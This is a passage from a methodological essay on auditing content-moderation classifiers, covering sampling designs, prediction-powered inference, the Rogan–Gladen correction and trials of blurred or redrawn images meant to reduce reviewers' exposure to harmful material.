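| At random from all of them | 400 | 195 |
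| By band, treating every view as equally costly | 166 | 77 |
| By band, treating only exposures as costly | 205 | 63 |

Splitting the sample by score removes about 60% of the exposures. Adding a penalty for exposure removes another 14 but requires about 40 extra views, which take 13 minutes. The auditor needs a rough estimate of the harmful share in each score band beforehand, perhaps from an earlier audit. A wrong estimate makes the sample less efficient but doesn't bias the result.

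If c_h counted only exposures, it would equal p_h, and the formula would reduce to W_h × √(1 − p_h). Harmful items are rare in every band of the passed items, so this is practically the same as W_h, and the best sample would be a plain random one. Sampling by score saves many hours of review but no exposures, because reviewers have to find about 96 harmful items to estimate the misses to within 20%, whichever bands they sample.

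A sensible auditor will weigh both reviewers' time and their exposure to harmful material. Suppose one exposure counts as much as 60 harmless views, or 20 minutes of work, and the auditor has 30,000 views to spend on the passed items. Under the rule that counts all views equally, about 1,750 of them go to the top band, which leads to 70 exposures. With the added weight on exposure, the top band gets about 980 views and exposures fall to 39. The standard error of the estimated number of misses rises only from 194 to 196, because most of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring remainder in either case. If the weight is ten times higher, exposures fall to 15 and the standard error is still only about 210.

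The studies of moderators can't supply the right price, since none of them measured the effect of one additional exposure. But in this example almost any reasonable price gives a better plan than zero, which is what an auditor implicitly uses when counting only labels or money. (An audit of 30,000 views is crude anyway, with a standard error of nearly 200 on a true figure of 500.)

### Letting a model label everything and correcting it

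Another way to get more out of each human label is to have a model label every item and use people to measure how wrong the model is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this approach its current name. Let f be the model's label for an item (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and Y the human one. With N items that only the model has labelled and n that people have labelled too, the estimated harmful share is

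θ = (average of f over the N items) + (average of Y − f over the n items)

Its variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

Suppose a second model examines all the flagged items and calls 52% of them harmful. Reviewers label 80 at random and find that the second model wrongly called three harmless items harmful and one harmful item harmless. The correction is (1 − 3)/80, or −2.5 points, so the estimated precision is 49.5%. If the second model had been much worse, the correction would have been larger and the confidence interval wider, but the estimate would still have been right on average.

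N is usually so large that the first variance term is negligible. The variance is then about Var(Y − f)/n, compared with Var(Y)/n for human labels alone. If half of the items are harmful, Var(Y) is 0.25. If the model agrees with people on 95% of items and errs equally often in both directions, Var(Y − f) is 0.05. The auditor therefore needs a fifth as many labels for the same precision. With 80 labels instead of 400, people view about 40 harmful items instead of 200.

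The auditor can reduce exposures further by sampling mostly from items the second model classified as harmless and weighting the results accordingly. With 125 views, about 100 of them from that group, the margin stays at 5 points and about 27 of the views are exposures.

The classifier under audit can't serve as the second model here. It has labelled every flagged item harmful, so its labels can't explain any of the variation in the human ones. If the platform has another model that correctly labels 95% of the items on which the first is right only half the time, it would do better to let that model make the decisions, unless running it on everything is too expensive. The new combination would then need its own audit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a general version of this limit. When the model acting as judge is no more accurate than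 the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels by more than half. In the paper's experiments, larger reductions appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

High agreement is also much less informative when harmful material is rare. The classifier in the example labels 99.9% of the 10 million uploads correctly. But 0.1% of all uploads are harmful and the classifier mislabels about 0.105% of all uploads, so Var(Y − f) is slightly larger than Var(Y). An auditor who sampled uploads at random and used human labels to correct the classifier's estimate would need about 5% more of those labels for the same precision than one who ignored the classifier.

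A tuned version of the method avoids this loss by multiplying the model's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how closely its labels follow the human ones. With the best weight, the auditor needs 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as without the model, where ρ is the correlation between model and human labels. In the example, ρ is 0.68, so the auditor needs about 54% as many. This helps with rare material, but the auditor still needs far more than a fifth as many labels.

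Most of this method is older than its name. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that their estimator for an average is the "difference estimator" from survey statistics. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, point out that the tuned version corresponds to another survey method, the generalised regression estimator. The formula's long history is a good reason to trust it. The newer work is mainly about whether it still works with few labels and modern AI models.

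In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) tested a similar problem. They took 568 conversations between users and AI assistants that experts had already labelled as risky or safe, hid all but 100 of the labels, and had a language model judge every conversation. The model called 65.5% of them risky, when the true figure was 52.5%. Confidence intervals based on the model's verdicts alone missed the true figure, while intervals corrected with the human labels contained it about as often as they should. Combining the two made the 100 human labels as informative as 143 to 157 labels used alone, a modest gain that is about what the formula predicts for a correlation of 0.59.

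*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) also found that, in a simulation with 500 items, 50 of which had human labels, the corrected intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time. However, the intervals averaged 19 to 43 percentage points wide, depending on the quality of the model, so correcting a poor model's labels may give an estimate too imprecise to be useful.

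Mani and colleagues show that the tuned version can do worse than human labels alone, because the auditor must estimate the weight from the same few labels and errors in the weight add noise. For data that follow a bell curve, tuning helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 100. They also found that using all the labels both to choose the weight and to calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the labels into halves avoids this. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives the number of human labels needed for a model of given accuracy, which can help an auditor plan for these effects.

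A related correction uses the classifier's error rates. If its recall is r and its false positive rate is f, it will flag a share m = rθ + f(1 − θ) of items when the true prevalence is θ. The auditor can solve for prevalence with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, θ = (m − f)/(r − f), which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for AI judges. In the example, the classifier flags 0.195% of uploads, and the formula correctly gives a prevalence of 0.1%. But if the auditor used a false positive rate of 0.11% when the true rate was 0.10%, the estimate would be about 0.09%, which is 10% too low. The same formula can correct labels that people assign to blurred images, if the auditor establishes the labelers' error rates by having a few images checked unblurred.

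### How platforms produce their published figures

Facebook estimates prevalence from samples of views. Facebook (2019) explained that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post seen once. *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) gave Facebook's first prevalence figure for hate speech, 0.10% to 0.11% of views from July to September 2020, based on labels from reviewers in different languages and regions. If that range was a 95% interval and Facebook had drawn views at random, it would have needed a sample of 1.6 million views, including about 1,700 violating ones. A score-weighted sample could have reached the same precision with far fewer labels.

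Sampling views is a reasonable way to measure what users encounter. It also reduces reviewers' exposure, because they need to label a popular video only once, however many of its views are sampled. But a sample of views is unlikely to include a recording of abuse that 50 people share in a private group, although the harm to the person in it doesn't depend on the size of the audience. An auditor who cares about such material should sample items as well as views.

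Wei and colleagues point out that prevalence and recall are connected, so a platform that publishes both its prevalence and its correct removals gives readers nearly enough to calculate its recall. The two figures have to use the same unit, because a count of removed posts can't be combined with a share of views. Prevalence measured after removals also covers only the violations that remained.

Meta's *Precision* describes estimating precision from samples of posts on which the company has taken action, with results given as 95% ranges. Sometimes two people label the same post and a third settles any disagreement. This improves the labels but exposes more people to graphic material. If precision is 90%, checking a sample of 400 removed posts involves 360 exposures to harmful material with one reviewer and 720 with two. To limit exposure, it would make sense to give the second reviewer only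 the posts that the first found doubtful.

Pinterest has gone furthest in taking people out of routine measurement. A language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 sampled items a day for each policy area that Dobi and colleagues describe. Before a new measurement goes live, the company compares the model's labels with the majority verdict of three people. Afterwards, reviewers check a random part of the daily sample. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a set of expert labels that the company also maintains for testing the model. Nobody has to view more material to test a new model on stored labels, as long as the stored items still resemble what users are posting.

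Dobi and colleagues say that the arrangement minimises human exposure to harmful content, which must be true for the bulk labelling. The effect on the human checks is less obvious, because score-weighted sampling makes the daily sample 6 to 11 times richer in violations, and the reviewers' items are drawn from that sample. Reviewers see fewer items than before, but a larger share of them are harmful.

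When violations are rare, even a very low false positive rate can inflate the prevalence measured by Pinterest's model, as with the classifier in the example. Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected figure and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once false positives reach roughly a tenth of the measured rate. The published trend can therefore contain some labelling error, though the company can use the reviewers' checks to notice when it grows.

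### Appeals and user reports

When users appeal decisions they think are wrong, someone checks each decision and the platform records who was right. These records provide labels without a separate audit, but the appealed items aren't a random sample because users choose which decisions to contest.

Suppose the classifier flags 9,990 harmless uploads and 9,500 harmful ones. Of the people who uploaded the harmless items, 20% appeal and all of them win. Of those who uploaded the harmful items, 5% appeal and all of them lose. The platform then receives 2,473 appeals and reverses 1,998 decisions. It could accurately report that it reversed only 10% of its decisions, and a critic could accurately report that 81% of appeals succeeded, but 51% of the decisions were wrong.

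Successful appeals give a lower bound on the number of false alarms. If the reversals are correct, the classifier made at least 1,998, so its precision can't be higher than about 90%. Successful appeals are also useful for finding new kinds of mistakes, and most of the items are harmless, so checking them involves relatively few exposures to harmful material. But how often innocent people appeal probably varies with language, confidence and trust in the platform, which makes comparisons between groups unreliable, because a community that rarely appeals will appear to suffer few mistakes.

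A platform could get the context that appeals provide by asking uploaders about a random sample of its decisions. When the auditor draws 400 flagged items, the platform could invite the uploaders to explain them before reviewers settle the labels. A father who had photographed his son for a doctor could then say so without having to know how to appeal. This could work for violence, war footage and nudity, but it wouldn't be acceptable for suspected CSAM that the police have yet to investigate, because it would warn suspects.

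Appeals don't help find misses, because nobody appeals against a decision to leave their video up. User reports identify some misses, but they are just as selective. Dobi and colleagues note that people don't report content they went looking for, and that prevalence at Pinterest correlates only weakly with confirmed reports. Members of a group that exists to exchange abuse videos may report nothing at all. Confirmed reports therefore give a minimum number of misses, and putting an upper bound on the total requires a random sample.

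Reviewers can introduce a similar bias. Liu warns that if violating videos take longer to check, leaving out unfinished reviews makes prevalence look lower than it is. Audits of disturbing material are especially prone to this bias because employers may let reviewers skip items they find too distressing, and those items are more likely to be harmful. The auditor should count skipped items separately and pass them to someone else, or at least report what the estimate would be if all of them were harmful.

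### When to stop and when to repeat an audit

An auditor who keeps sampling until the result looks good may get a good result by luck. Fixing the stopping rule in advance is safer. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) describes an evaluation that obtains the expensive label only where it is worth the cost and stops when the budget runs out. The budget could instead be a limit on how much harmful material reviewers see.

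If reviewers stop after a fixed number of exposures, the raw precision is slightly biased upward, because the last item is always harmful. If reviewers reach a limit of 20 exposures on the 41st flagged item, the raw precision is 20/41, or 48.8%. The unbiased estimate leaves the last item out of both counts, which gives 19/40, or 47.5%.

Often the auditor needs a decision rather than a precise figure. If a supplier claims that its classifier's precision is at least 80% and reviewers find 10 harmful items among 20 random flags, the claim is almost certainly false, since a classifier that good would do so badly only about three times in a thousand. This test exposes reviewers to about 10 harmful items, whereas measuring precision to within 5 points exposes them to 195. Rejecting a claim that was only slightly too high would take a larger sample.

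Audits also go out of date as uploaders learn what the classifier misses, new conflicts produce new footage, and developers update their models. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the human-labelled items come from the same population as the rest. Merad and colleagues call this "the assumption most often violated in practice", usually because the labels are older than the material they are supposed to correct.

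If the number of items in each score band changes but the harmful share within each band stays the same, the auditor can keep the old labels and reweight the bands without exposing anyone to more material. Automatic checks on score distributions and topics can indicate when reusing the labels is no longer safe. If the scores become less accurate, a properly weighted sample should still be right on average. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, severe deterioration left the estimate almost unbiased but made the interval 63% wider. Automatic checks may miss a new kind of abuse that the classifier scores as harmless, so the auditor has to continually review a small random sample of low-scoring items.

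Frequent checks make a false alarm more likely. If a classifier is exactly at the permitted error rate and each weekly check has a 5% chance of wrongly raising an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 93%. Merad and colleagues include a method in their software that keeps this total chance below a chosen level, however often the auditor checks. It uses wider bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. The method averages over the whole history, so it reacts slowly if the classifier's performance suddenly declines after a long stable period. Restricting it to recent data makes it react faster.

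The method requires at least 50 human labels in each batch. For flagged items, that means about 24 exposures a week, or nearly 1,300 a year, more than six times as many as in the single audit. Weekly human checks are therefore hard to justify for the worst material, unless there are signs that the classifier or the content has changed.

### Who should do the remaining viewing

With the designs above that require fewer exposures, auditing the flagged items by band takes 63 exposures and finding 96 misses near the threshold takes another 96. The platform has to decide whether to assign these roughly 160 exposures to one person or split them among ten or a hundred people.

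Whether to spread the views across many people or give them to a few depends on how harm accumulates. If each additional exposure does more damage than the last, total harm is lowest when everyone sees the same small number. If the first exposure does most of the damage, it is better for a few people to do all the viewing. If every exposure does the same damage, the division doesn't affect the total, and fairness is the only remaining consideration. The surveys are inconclusive, though the jump in distress that Spence and DeMarco found among daily viewers favours spreading the views.

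For violent material, a small group of volunteers with a daily limit seems the best choice. Ten people could finish the audit in two working weeks with fewer than two exposures a day each, far fewer than a moderator has in an ordinary shift. Giving a hundred people one or two exposures each would require training all of them, make the labels less consistent, and expose people who have never seen such material, some of whom may react badly. People who already moderate this content are the obvious candidates, but the audit should replace part of their usual work rather than add to it.

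Sampling audits are fair only if reviewers volunteer freely, and a contractor who fears losing shifts for saying no hasn't freely consented. Reviewers should be able to leave the group without giving a reason. The employer should also track the total each person has seen across all audits, since someone who reviews for three teams can exceed a daily limit even if each team stays within it.

Auditors have much less choice about how to divide the viewing when the material is CSAM or weapons instructions. Only authorised people may view CSAM, so the auditor can't spread the work beyond them, and police units are already under strain. Weapons instructions become more dangerous as more people learn how to make the weapon. One vetted chemist who reads 160 sets of instructions for the same nerve agent learns little more than from the first working set, whereas giving one set each to 160 chemists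 could teach many more people how to make it.

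## Blurred, greyscale and described versions of the material

Better sampling reduces the number of harmful items that reviewers have to see. An auditor can also try to make each view less harmful by showing a version of the item with some detail removed. This is called blurred review, and it includes greyscale, cropping and written descriptions as well as blurring. The version must protect reviewers but keep the detail they need to label the item accurately enough to score a classifier.

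### Ways to remove detail

Fixed blur, which the reviewer can't undo, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Averaging over a wider area makes the blur stronger. Greyscale keeps the shapes and removes the colour, including the red of blood. Both methods treat every part of every image alike, so neither requires a judgement about what the image shows.

In *Toward Safer Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) asked how little of an image a reviewer needs to see to classify it correctly. They designed three interactive tools that start with a heavily blurred image. A slider lets the reviewer adjust the blur across the whole image. With click-to-reveal, each click permanently uncovers a small region, and with hover-to-reveal, a region stays clear only while the pointer is over it. A reviewer who uncovers a wound and recognises it can stop there,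 without looking at the victim's face.

Video moderators can also turn off the sound. Facebook introduced controls for muting and blurring in 2019. Muting spares the reviewer the screams, but also removes speech that might reveal who filmed the video and why.

Other methods use AI to change what the reviewer sees. A model can crop or blur only the part of an image that it classifies as disturbing, redraw the whole image as a pencil sketch or cartoon, or replace it with a written description. These methods could preserve more useful information than a uniform blur, but the reviewer's label then depends on the model's output.

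### What blurring does to the labels

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) compared the three interactive tools with two strengths of fixed blur and with unblurred images. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person sorted nine images (three sexual, three violent or gory, and three harmless) and then said whether they would feel "emotionally drained" if this were their job.

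| Version shown | Accuracy compared with unblurred images | Would feel drained |
|---|---|---|
| Unblurred | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | −11.5 points | 30% |
| Fixed strong blur | −26.9 points | 19% |
| Slider | −4.5 points | 36% |
| Click-to-reveal | −1.6 points | 51% |
| Hover-to-reveal | +0.4 points | 18% |

Both fixed blurs significantly reduced accuracy. None of the interactive tools did, which makes sense because people can use them to uncover whatever they need. The slider may still have caused a loss too small for the study to detect. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of items, an extra 4.5% of wrong labels would make its measured error rate nearly meaningless.

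Das and colleagues also removed ambiguous images from their collection, so their results apply to distinguishing gore from harmless photographs but provide little evidence about distinguishing real torture from staged scenes.

Fixed blur also reduced accuracy in a study of video. In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 280 people ten clips of car crashes and asked about the weather, the location and the number of cars involved. The average score out of 30 was 22.4 for people who saw the original clips, 21.1 with greyscale, 18.0 with blurring and 13.2 with a cartoon filter.

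In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (2026), Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues found that blurring images barely reduced people's ability to identify those that broke the rules. In their first study, 309 people acted as moderators and judged 32 images, shown unmodified, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Of 14 images that clearly broke the rules, people identified an average of 13.6 when the images were unmodified, 13.5 when they were blurred and 13.4 when they were in greyscale.

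This is weak evidence that people label blurred images accurately. The researchers chose the 14 images because nearly everyone in earlier tests recognised the violation in every format. They also replaced images, or reduced the blur, when pilot viewers couldn't tell what an image showed. They then excluded participants who got more than three of the 14 wrong, or who misjudged any of the eight harmless or ambiguous images. These exclusions were a sensible way to check that people were paying attention, but they would also have removed anyone the blur had badly misled.

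### Whether the viewers feel better

In the study by Das and colleagues, hover-to-reveal significantly reduced predicted emotional exhaustion compared with unblurred images, and the slider increased positive mood. Negative mood didn't differ between the groups. Participants predicted their exhaustion by imagining a full-time job after seeing only nine images. The groups were small, and the published percentages suggest that about 30 people answered after seeing unblurred images and 38 after using hover-to-reveal.

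Das and colleagues counted clicks and mouse movements, which don't show how much of each image people eventually uncovered. If someone has to uncover most of a violent image to classify it, the tool may have delayed exposure without preventing it.

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) reports a test of greyscale and blurring on moderators in Google's live review queues. The moderators reviewed unmodified images for two weeks and then modified ones for another two. Positive mood rose among the 76 who switched to greyscale. It fell among the 37 who switched to blurred images, even though they could hover over an image to see the original. Moderators found the blur frustrating to work with. Neither change affected negative mood.

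A major strength of this study is that it used working moderators and real material. But all the moderators saw the unmodified images first, so they knew when the supposed protection began and may have expected to feel better. Something else about their work could also have changed between the two periods.

Lewitzka and colleagues avoided this problem in their first study by assigning people to one format at random. Besides mood and anxiety, they measured intrusive memories, a common symptom of PTSD. After the moderation task, participants read neutral science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind. Blur and greyscale made no significant difference to anxiety, positive or negative mood, or the number of intrusive memories. The blur group reported about 40% more intrusive memories than the group that saw unmodified images, but this could easily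 have been chance.

In a second study, 365 people chose their own format, as moderators at Facebook can. Only 14% chose blur and 16% chose greyscale. The people who chose these filters had about the same changes in anxiety and mood as those who chose the original images, and about as many intrusive memories, but they found the memories more distressing. They may have been more sensitive to begin with, so this doesn't mean that the filters made the memories more distressing.

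Two-thirds of those who chose greyscale said it reduced the images' impact, but their measured reactions were no milder. An employer therefore can't establish that a filter works by asking moderators whether it helped.

### Do people imagine what is hidden?

Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that viewers fill in the missing detail. Someone who sees a blurred image of a person asleep on the ground might picture a corpse, and a dark puddle in a greyscale photograph might look like blood. If the imagined scene is vivid enough, it could be as upsetting as the original and as likely to come to mind again later.

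In the first study, people who saw blurred images rated their effort to imagine the details at 3.8 out of 4, and those who saw greyscale images rated their effort to imagine the colours at 2.8. This fits the explanation, but the two groups answered differently worded questions, and the researchers say the data can't show that imagination was the cause. In the second study, people who had chosen modified images remembered them less vividly than the others (2.8 against 3.2 out of 4). If imagination had fully replaced the missing detail, the two groups' memories should have been about equally vivid.

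A simpler explanation is that these filters didn't hide enough. The researchers had kept the blur mild enough for people to recognise the content, and knowing that a photograph shows a dead body may be most of what makes it upsetting. Under either explanation, a version clear enough to label may still disturb the viewer. A stronger blur should reduce the distress if it comes from recognising the scene, but could increase it if it comes from imagining the scene.

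### How far the trials really conflict

None of the trials by Das, by Karunakaran and by Lewitzka and their colleagues found a reduction in negative mood. Their results differ mainly on positive mood, which rose with a slider in one trial and with greyscale in another, fell with blur at Google, and didn't depend on the format in the randomised trial.

Part of the difference may come from how much control viewers had. A slider lets them decide again for each image, whereas Lewitzka and colleagues had people pick one format for the whole session or gave them no choice. Feeling in control might improve someone's mood even if it doesn't make the images less upsetting. That would fit Mitchell and colleagues' survey of investigators, in which those with more control over their assignments reported less depression.

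The randomised trial is good evidence that a fixed blur or greyscale doesn't have a large immediate benefit for ordinary adults who view a few dozen images, but it was too small to rule out a modest one. It also doesn't show what happens to professionals after six months, when even a slight benefit per image might add up. None of these trials randomly assigned professionals to interactive blurring and then measured intrusive memories, which is the experiment an auditor would most want.

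Working moderators also have reasons to leave the filters off. Half of the people who chose unmodified images in the second study said they wanted to make accurate decisions. Professionals may care even more about accuracy, because some have to meet a 98% target while spending less than 30 seconds on each item. Lewitzka and colleagues cite a survey of moderators that found access to the tools varies. An auditor can at least offer the tools to everyone and remove the time pressure. Hover-to-reveal with optional greyscale seems the best default for violent images, since it reduces accuracy only a little and may help some people. Until there is better evidence that blurring protects reviewers, the auditor should count every blurred view of a harmful item as a full exposure.

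### Drawings, cartoons and rewording

*Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2023) tested five image filters on 107 people, most of them journalists and human rights investigators. The aim was to find a filter that removes the distress but keeps the information. Participants described what they thought a filtered image showed, rated how disturbing the filtered versions were, and said how much they would use each filter at work.

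| Filter | Could interpret the image | How disturbing (1–5) | Would use at work (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil drawing | 97% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Coloured drawing | 82% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Painting | 81% | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Full blur | 7% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Blur on the disturbing part only | 96% | 3.4 | 3.5 |

The pencil drawing did best overall. One participant could tell from it that a man was dead and inferred from a bystander's flip-flops that the people around him were civilians. The drawing also reduced the average rating of negative feelings by 30%, from 2.16 to 1.50. Because the scale starts at 1, this was more than half of the largest possible reduction.

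These figures probably overstate the protection. Participants rated the filtered image and then the original, so they could guess which one was supposed to feel worse. The researchers also used a different image for each filter to measure interpretability and negative feelings, and some images were easier to understand or less upsetting than others. The disturbance ratings in the table are a fairer comparison because everyone saw the same four images with every filter. Even so, saying what an image shows is easier than deciding whether it breaks a rule.

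The participants most wanted to use partial blur, although they had rated it the most disturbing. It preserved the details they needed for their work. Many said they would eventually have to look at the original and saw the filters as a way to prepare for it.

In the car crash study, the cartoon filter was the only visual filter that seemed to help emotionally. None of ten negative emotions rose significantly among people who saw the cartoon version, compared with six for the original clips, six for greyscale and five for blur. But Lee and colleagues tested for changes within each group of 40 people, not for differences between the groups, so the benefit is less certain than these counts suggest. People who saw the cartoons answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so they may have been calmer simply because they couldn't see what was happening.

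Lee and colleagues also tried interleaving the crashes with pleasant videos, such as landscapes and baby animals. Only one negative emotion rose significantly, and the average score was 21.1, close to that of people who watched the crashes alone. An auditor could use this method without altering the evidence.

Rewording is the closest equivalent to a filter for written material. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 80 people in South Korea moderate 100 news comments, half of them hateful. Some saw the originals. Others saw versions that hid the target of the comment, replaced offensive phrases with milder ones written by a language model, or did both and let people click to see the original words.

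The rewording didn't measurably protect people. Everyone felt worse and more tired afterwards, whichever version they read, although 75% of those who saw only the reworded phrases said the rewording had protected their wellbeing. Accuracy was 79% with the original comments and between 75% and 80% with the modified ones, but the groups had only 20 people each, which is too few to rule out a loss in accuracy of several percentage points. People who saw reworded comments took about 40% longer.

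People rated the hateful comments as less severe when they read modified versions. The originals scored 3.9 out of 5 for severity, and all of the modified versions scored about 3.6. A platform that removes only severe hate speech would therefore have to adjust its threshold before using labels from reworded text.

To preserve the meaning of each comment, Park and colleagues had the model write ten versions, used software to discard those that differed too much from the original, and had two researchers pick the best three. This was reasonable for an experiment, but an auditor can't use the same check to protect reviewers, because it requires someone to read every original.

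None of these experiments replaced an image with a written description. A description could help reviewers check the part of a label that depends on applying a rule. For example, a police analyst who has already viewed an image could describe it, and several lawyers could then decide independently whether the law prohibits what she describes. Even if they agreed, she could have misjudged the child's age. Descriptions are also unlikely to help with weapons instructions, because a reviewer needs the steps to judge whether a recipe would work, and a summary that includes them is as dangerous as the original.

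### Correcting the labels for the blur

An auditor can get a good estimate of a classifier's precision from labels based on blurred images, even if the labels are often wrong, provided the auditor knows how often they are wrong. Suppose reviewers see blurred versions of 1,000 flagged images, of which 750 are harmful. They recognise 70% of the harmful images (525) and wrongly mark 10% of the harmless ones (25) as harmful. An auditor who did not correct for these errors would count 550 harmful images and report a precision of 55%, when the true figure is 75%.

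The Rogan–Gladen estimator recovers the true harmful share, θ, from the share that reviewers mark as harmful (m), their recall on blurred images (r) and their false positive rate (f):

θ = (m − f) / (r − f) = (0.55 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.75

Medical statisticians usually write the formula in terms of sensitivity (the same as recall) and specificity (1 − f, or 90% here). *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when r equals f. Reviewers are then equally likely to mark harmless and harmful images as harmful, so their labels contain no information about precision. Reviewers would be close to this point with the full blur, which only 7% of the journalists could interpret.

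The correction applies only to the total, so the auditor learns that about 750 of the 1,000 images are harmful, but not which ones. A developer therefore can't use the result to find the classifier's mistakes.

It also magnifies random error, because the formula divides any error in m by r − f. To estimate a precision of 75% to within 5 percentage points, an auditor needs about 288 unblurred labels, or 1,056 blurred ones if r and f are known exactly. Reviewers would see 216 harmful images unblurred or 792 blurred. If harm adds up across views, blurring would reduce the total only if a blurred view did less than about 27% as much harm as an unblurred one. None of the trials found that a fixed blur reduces harm nearly that much.

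A better filter would make this much easier. If reviewers looking at pencil drawings recognised 95% of harmful images and wrongly marked 5% of harmless ones as harmful, the auditor would need about 378 labels, and reviewers would see 284 harmful drawings. The audit would then do less harm overall if each drawing were at least about a quarter less harmful than the original.

### Measuring the reviewers' error rates

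To measure r and f, the auditor needs images whose correct labels are known, which usually means somebody has seen them unblurred. Suppose the auditor has 100 of the flagged images labelled in both blurred and unblurred form. About 75 will be harmful, which is enough to measure r only to within about 10 percentage points. The corrected precision would be 90% if r were 60%, and 64% if r were 80%. The 100 unblurred labels alone would give a precision of 75%, plus or minus 8.5 points, so in this case the auditor would do better to ignore the blurred labels.

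The tuned version of prediction-powered inference would make better use of the blurred labels by treating them as if they came from a model. But with reviewers this inaccurate, even unlimited blurred labels would reduce the number of unblurred labels needed by only about 27%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction makes more sense if the auditor can measure r and f without new unblurred views. A platform can blur a selection of images that moderators have already labelled and show them to reviewers who haven't seen them. One such test could serve several audits, as long as the reviewers, the filter and the kind of material stay much the same. Similarly, according to *From case counts to probability sampling*, a study of disease surveillance, the estimator is unbiased in large samples if the test characteristics stay constant.

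Error rates can differ even between two groups of images on the same platform. The harmless images that a classifier flags, such as scenes from horror films and surgery, tend to look like harmful ones. Suppose reviewers looking at blurred images wrongly mark as harmful 10% of ordinary harmless images, but 30% of the harmless images that the classifier flags. If the true precision is 75%, they will mark 60% of the flagged images as harmful. An auditor who used the 10% rate in the correction would report a precision of 83%. Auditors should therefore measure f on earlier false alarms, not on a random sample of uploads.

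Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the estimator often gives negative results. If nearly everything in a sample is harmless, f is 10%, and reviewers mark only 9% of images, the formula gives a harmful share of −1.7%. The correction is therefore poorly suited to finding misses among passed items. Izbicki and colleagues also object that analysts often treat estimated error rates as certain. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several standard confidence intervals do this, and that Rogan and Gladen's own interval, which allows for the uncertainty, performs poorly. An auditor can instead recalculate the result many times, drawing m, r and f from their plausible ranges each time.

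For items the classifier passed, it is better for reviewers to look at blurred versions first and open only the images they mark. If 2,400 images fall just below the classifier's threshold and 96 of them are harmful, reviewers with the same error rates as before would mark about 67 of the harmful images and 230 harmless ones. Opening these 297 would remove the false alarms, and dividing 67 by the recall of 70% would give the correct total of 96. Reviewers would see 29 fewer harmful images unblurred, and they would know roughly what to expect before opening the rest. But they would also have seen all 96 blurred, so this is worthwhile only if a blurred view does less than about 30% of the harm of an unblurred one.

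### When the audited AI prepares what reviewers see

The correction can't fix an audit in which reviewers see only the classifier's own descriptions. Suppose a model misclassifies a scene from a horror film as torture and describes it to a reviewer as "a man being burned while tied to a chair". The reviewer will reasonably label it as torture, and the audit will count the mistake as a correct detection. If the same model misses real torture and describes the video as two men talking in a garage, the reviewer will confirm that it is harmless. The classifier could then appear to have perfect precision and recall, however many mistakes it makes.

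In the formula, r and f then both approach 100% among flagged items, because reviewers mark everything the model describes as harmful. The denominator goes to zero and the labels contain no information about precision. An auditor who had measured r and f using descriptions written by people wouldn't notice the problem.

AI-selected crops can mislead a reviewer even when they contain nothing false. A model that has mistaken an operation for an assault may crop the image to the wound and leave out the surgeon's gloves. Partial blur hides the part that the model classifies as disturbing, which may be the part the reviewer most needs to check. Sarridis and colleagues found that people who saw a partially blurred image relied mainly on the areas that remained clear.

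Partial blur also protects reviewers least when they are looking for abuse the model missed. If the model doesn't detect a new kind of abuse, it won't blur that part of the image, and the reviewer will see it without warning. Blurring the whole image avoids this problem.

Even a filter that preserves every relevant detail can reveal how the classifier labelled an image. Sarridis and colleagues describe a system in which one model identifies potentially disturbing images and another applies the filter to them. If the first model is the one under audit, reviewers will see flagged images as drawings and passed images as photographs. They can then tell how each image was labelled before judging it themselves, and may defer to that label, as the Dutch police reviewers may have done with their colleagues' votes. The auditor should therefore apply the same filter to every image in the sample. Park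 and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by marking ordinary words in the harmless comments, so that participants couldn't identify hate speech by the marks alone.

Having a different model write the descriptions or choose the crops would help, but two models may misunderstand the same image. Reviewers should therefore be able to ask for the original whenever a description seems incomplete. The auditor should also have people label the originals for a random part of the sample, without seeing the AI's version first. If a quarter of the classifier's flags are wrong and its descriptions conceal every mistake, checking the originals of 20 flagged items would reveal at least one mistake more than 99% of the time, though about 15 of those originals would be harmful.

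## Tests in which the developer never sees the material

All the methods described so far require someone to look at harmful items, or blurred versions of them, each time an auditor checks a classifier. But police forces and hotlines already hold large collections that their staff have viewed and labelled in their ordinary work. A developer can test a classifier against those labels without anyone viewing the items again, or can test it on lawful material that resembles the harmful material.

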